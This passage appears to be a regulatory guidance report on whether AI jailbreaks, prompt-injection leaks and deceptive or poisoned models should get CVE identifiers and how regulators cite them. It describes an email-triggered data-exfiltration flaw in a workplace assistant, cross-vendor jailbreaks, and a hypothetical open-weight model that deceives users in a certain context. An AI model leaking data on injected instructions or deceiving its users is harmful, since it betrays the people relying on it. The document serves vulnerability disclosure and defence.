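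If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether the flaw qualifies and can direct another authority to assign it a CVE number. MITRE, an authority of last resort, also accepts requests from finders if the vendor won't ask for a number or can't be reached.

Under the rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Authorities should normally accept a vendor's own finding that a flaw exists. They may not base the decision solely on whether a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If they are still unsure after a reasonable effort, they should assign a number.

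A record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a public source with more information. It should also list the fixed versions. The rules don't require a severity score or an account of how to carry out the attack.

A CVE record can be short. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, that let an outsider extract a user's data by sending an email. The description is one sentence, which attributes the leak to "AI command injection". Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw clearly warranted a CVE identifier because an attacker could reach someone else's data and the vendor could fix it.

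### Reserving a number, and disputing one

A vendor can reserve a CVE number before anything is public. OpenAI often reserves one once it has confirmed a flaw and started on a fix (OpenAI, 2025). It gives the number to the person who reported the flaw, but publishes nothing under it until disclosure. Everyone covered by the embargo can then use the number in emails without describing the flaw each time. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the authority that issued the number must cancel it.

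A regulator that accidentally prints a reserved CVE number in a decision could end the embargo, because the CVE Program's rules say the numbering authority should publish the record within 72 hours of learning that someone else has made the number public. A record can't be the first public disclosure of a flaw, but the regulator's own notice can serve as the required public source if anyone can read it without logging in and it supports what the record contains.

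Anyone may dispute whether something is a vulnerability or whether its record is accurate. If the parties can't agree, the authority may mark the record "disputed" with an explanation, or reject it. Both outcomes are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 120 records marked as disputed and 85 rejected after publication, out of about 40,000 labelled 2025.

The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October describe a debate about CVE records that remain permanently disputed. Some participants wanted a group with varied perspectives to make a final ruling, while others preferred to show both positions and let users decide. A regulator that cites a disputed record should disclose the dispute and explain which side its own tests support.

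### The list of flaws that attackers are using

A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting it. CISA lists exploited flaws separately in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy.

According to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), in June 2026 CISA began accepting nominations from the public, and a new directive made the list the formal trigger for repair deadlines at federal agencies, some as short as three days. The following week's issue explained that the directive had replaced fixed deadlines with a risk score.

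If a flaw in an AI product is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the regulator should say so prominently, because customers have to act sooner. A flaw's absence from the list is only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it, because CISA can't list a jailbreak that has no CVE number, even if criminals use it every day.

### Which AI findings qualify

Ordinary security flaws in AI products qualify for CVE records like any others. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used an AI system to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 and classed 1.57%, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two-thirds of those were traditional flaws. The CVE program was built for findings like the Artifactory flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026. Flaws in the unreleased model that exploited it don't qualify, because CVE numbering authorities shouldn't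 number flaws in products that were never publicly available.

Jailbreaks are much harder to fit into the CVE system. The August rules advise authorities not to treat a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. The rule does not mention AI, but a filter that screens prompts for signs of misuse is an imperfect detector. Some bypasses do have CVE records, including several for picklescan, a tool that checks model files for malicious code, but those bypasses relied on particular gaps that its developer could close.

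The definition's reference to security policies supports the opposite argument. A developer that advertises its model as resistant to misuse has arguably set an explicit policy, which a jailbreak violates. Under the rules, authorities should use judgement about violations of a security "policy or claim", so a regulator could make this argument, though the developer would probably reply that it never promised perfect detection.

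One such disagreement arose in April 2025, when CERT/CC's note VU#667211 reported two jailbreaks that worked with almost identical wording on many companies' chatbots. It listed eight affected services for one and seven for the other. CERT/CC considered this evidence of a systemic weakness, though it rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own. DeepSeek replied that the model had hallucinated the supposed internal instructions in the report, and that it considered the method "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability.

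The note has a CERT/CC number but lists no CVE number. Its text describes DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but its machine-readable data marks DeepSeek's products as not affected by one of them. A security tool that reads only the data would therefore report DeepSeek's products to customers as unaffected by that jailbreak.

The CVE Program has yet to settle the question. Its AI working group began in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran, and in January 2025 the program's board was expecting a draft document from the group. By October the group had a draft playbook on prompt injection and on model files that can run malicious code when a program loads them. In it, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. No final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

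The CVE Program held a forum on AI on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the program's notes (CVE Program, 2026), participants mostly discussed flaws that AI finds in other software. They did not reach a clear consensus on broader changes to the program.

### Should jailbreaks and misalignment have numbers?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query exactly as designed, and argues that the application that let an attacker send the query is at fault and should get the CVE. It also argues that a CVE should help users find and fix a problem in one product, whereas most attacks on models work against the whole class of models. It makes one possible exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training so that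 a hidden trigger changes its behaviour.

NVIDIA sells AI products and would have to handle some of these reports, but its argument works well for the Copilot flaw, where the application gave the model access to private data. It is less convincing for a model that deceives its users without that access. In that case, no application has failed to control a query, and the developer may be the only one who can correct the behaviour.

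CVE records can cover hosted models, despite the further objection that these models have no fixed version. The lack of a version is inconvenient, but the CVE rules let a record identify a product by date and have a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Open-weight models do have fixed versions, because each release is a fixed file.

A flaw doesn't have to appear on every run to get a CVE record. The standard in the CVE rules is "reasonable evidence", and the catalogue already contains software flaws that depend on chance timing. StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* nevertheless gives the variation in models' results from run to run as a reason not to follow a CISA recommendation to track model flaws with something like CVE.

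Weaknesses shared across models are harder to count. CVE rules generally give separate numbers to flaws that vendors can fix independently. If one prompt works on eight companies' models and each company must repair its own filter, the prompt could need eight numbers. A reworded prompt that gets past an incomplete repair might need another, because numbering authorities may either assign a new number or reuse the old one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that simple public techniques can produce hundreds of universal jailbreaks, so a few testers could generate more entries than anyone could use.

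The CVE catalogue has little capacity for AI model flaws. It gained 48,171 records in 2025. In April 2026 a Cisco engineer forecast about 70,000 for the year, but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws in June was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before April. At the July forum, people who process reports described large backlogs, duplicates and polished AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

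Jerry Gamblin, a researcher who spoke at the forum, argued that this growth isn't a catastrophe because CVE is only a naming system. That is a fair point about software flaws, because customers can usually use the name to find a fix and install it, but they could seldom act on an identifier for a jailbreak in a hosted model.

Supporters of numbering also have a good argument. Zafran argues that AI-specific problems take longer to get from discovery to repair because they lack identifiers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* also recommends building new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products, but the June dispute over Fable 5 supports their position, since officials and the company involved did not consistently name the same model.

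The companies with the most at stake are also the first to decide whether a flaw in their products gets a CVE number. OpenAI is the numbering authority for its own products, but it excludes jailbreaks and generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its servers. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's bug bounty for infrastructure and code also excludes jailbreaks, though it gives an email address for reporting them.

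The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* doesn't address this conflict of interest. For six months, it lets leading AI companies number flaws they find in other organisations' products, subject to human checks. The August rules give outsiders some protection. A numbering authority must offer a way to request a number without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it, or it loses its right to decide first.

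The CVE rules already contain the best test for a regulator. They recommend disclosing and numbering a flaw if it could cause significant harm or if people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. The second condition separates findings that benefit from a public number from those that mainly need a private fix. Under this test, a leaking assistant and a deceptive open-weight model should usually get numbers, while most jailbreaks of hosted models don't need them.

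### Other databases

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts findings that CVE would probably reject. AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring kind of failure. AVID's current release contains only reports, because people still disagree about what an AI vulnerability is. The first 58 reports for 2026 restate CVE records, the next 66 cover jailbreaks and prompt injections, and many of the rest are automated test results for a single model.

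The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) can record a failure as a measurement, with data and a metric, which suits behaviour that appears in only some runs, such as 40% of them. Its main drawback for a regulator is that many report titles name the jailbreak technique, so citing a report could reveal more to attackers than the decision itself does.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a vulnerability database that was still in beta in May 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. The database draws heavily on CVE records, so it doesn't solve what to do with jailbreaks. ENISA also supervises some numbering authorities, and *Policy Pulse* reported that it appointed a new one on 1 July. *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* explains that DIVD, a Dutch institute, switched from MITRE's supervision to ENISA's partly because of American budget cuts. ENISA is a natural place for European regulators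 to ask who should number a flaw.

In the United States, NIST adds information such as severity scores to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database. A bill that *Policy Pulse* covered in May would direct NIST to add AI systems to this database and work with CISA to set up a process for reporting AI vulnerabilities. Congress would still have to define an AI vulnerability, and NIST is already struggling with the database. *Policy Pulse* reported that an inspector general found NIST's backlog had grown from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000 and its severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time.

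| Catalogue | Would it take a jailbreak? | Main use in a decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Probably not, under the August 2026 rules | Linking a product to its fix | The accused vendor may control the record |
| CERT/CC notes | Yes, at least once | A problem shared by several vendors | May describe the technique |
| AVID | Yes | Failures that vary from run to run | Titles often name the technique |
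| EU vulnerability database | Probably only with a CVE number | European information on known flaws | Still in beta in May 2026 |
| US National Vulnerability Database | Not unless the rules or the law change | Extra data on known flaws | Large backlog |

### What citing a number gains and risks

An enforcement decision doesn't change after publication unless the regulator amends it, but an authority should update a CVE record when a fix appears or important information turns out to be wrong. Security tools also read the record's product and version fields automatically, so they can alert customers who would never read an enforcement decision. If one case involves three flaws in the same assistant, giving each its own CVE number makes it clear which ones the firm has fixed.

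The biggest risk of publishing a flaw's number is that people can search for it. Microsoft's record for the Copilot flaw contains almost no detail, but Aim Security, which found the flaw, published a long technical account under the name EchoLeak. If a regulator had left the method out of a decision but cited the number, a reader could have searched for the number and found the method in seconds.

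Before citing a record, officials should therefore read everything it links to and search for its number elsewhere. The panel should treat the pages they find as part of the draft. If those pages contain a working method for exploiting the flaw and the flaw is still open, the regulator can leave the number out for now, unless customers need it to find the right protection. Omitting the number achieves little if people can find the same pages by searching for the product's name and the type of flaw.

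An accused vendor that is also the numbering authority can write the record in its own favour, mark the flaw as fixed too early or reject the record. The regulator should keep a dated copy of the record, state its own test results in the decision and challenge any error through the dispute process. It should also explain that a flaw can exist without a CVE number, because a defendant may argue otherwise.

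Requesting a number also discloses information, because the request goes to an organisation outside the case. The regulator's lawyers should check that the law allows the disclosure, and staff should send only what that organisation needs to identify the flaw.

The regulator should also give every finding a label, such as "Case 12, finding 3", whether or not it gets a CVE number. The label should reveal nothing about the method. If the finding later gets an outside number, the regulator can add it to the decision.

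### Identifiers for the three cases

In Case A, the universal jailbreak in a closed model, the regulator should use its own label and not ask for a CVE number, because a public record would mostly attract attention to the jailbreak. This would be true even if the regulator successfully argued that safeguards which failed in 312 of 400 attempts were fundamentally ineffective, and that the developer's advertising set a security policy. If several rivals' models share the weakness, CERT/CC could coordinate the repairs under a private reference.

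Case B, the leaking email assistant, closely resembles the Copilot flaw and should have a CVE number. The regulator can ask the software firm to reserve one on day 0, or ask MITRE if the firm refuses. If the firm runs the assistant only on its own servers, the record needs the tag for hosted services. The authority can publish the record alongside the regulator's warning to customers.

Other assistants built on the same model may need their own CVE numbers. Under the CVE rules, if a shared component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets a separate number. The model here can be used securely, because a firm can deny the assistant permission to send data outside the company. If attackers are already using the flaw, the regulator should also nominate it for CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities.

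Case C, the open-weight model that deceives its users in a certain context, is the hardest to classify but would benefit most from a number. Copies and modified versions circulate under many names, and businesses need to know whether theirs descends from the affected release. A single record could list all the versions known to share the weakness. If someone planted the behaviour deliberately, the case for a number is fairly strong. The rules allow authorities to number products that someone has modified to be malicious, and even NVIDIA accepts a possible exception for poisoned models.

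If the deception arose by accident in training, an authority might refuse to assign a CVE number, and the regulator could reasonably appeal to the rule that favours assigning one in cases of doubt. The record could appear with the day 30 alert and name the affected and corrected versions but not the context, which the authority could add once the regulator has published it. If the request fails, the regulator could submit a measurement to AVID, with a neutral title and the success rates, and cite it in its decision.
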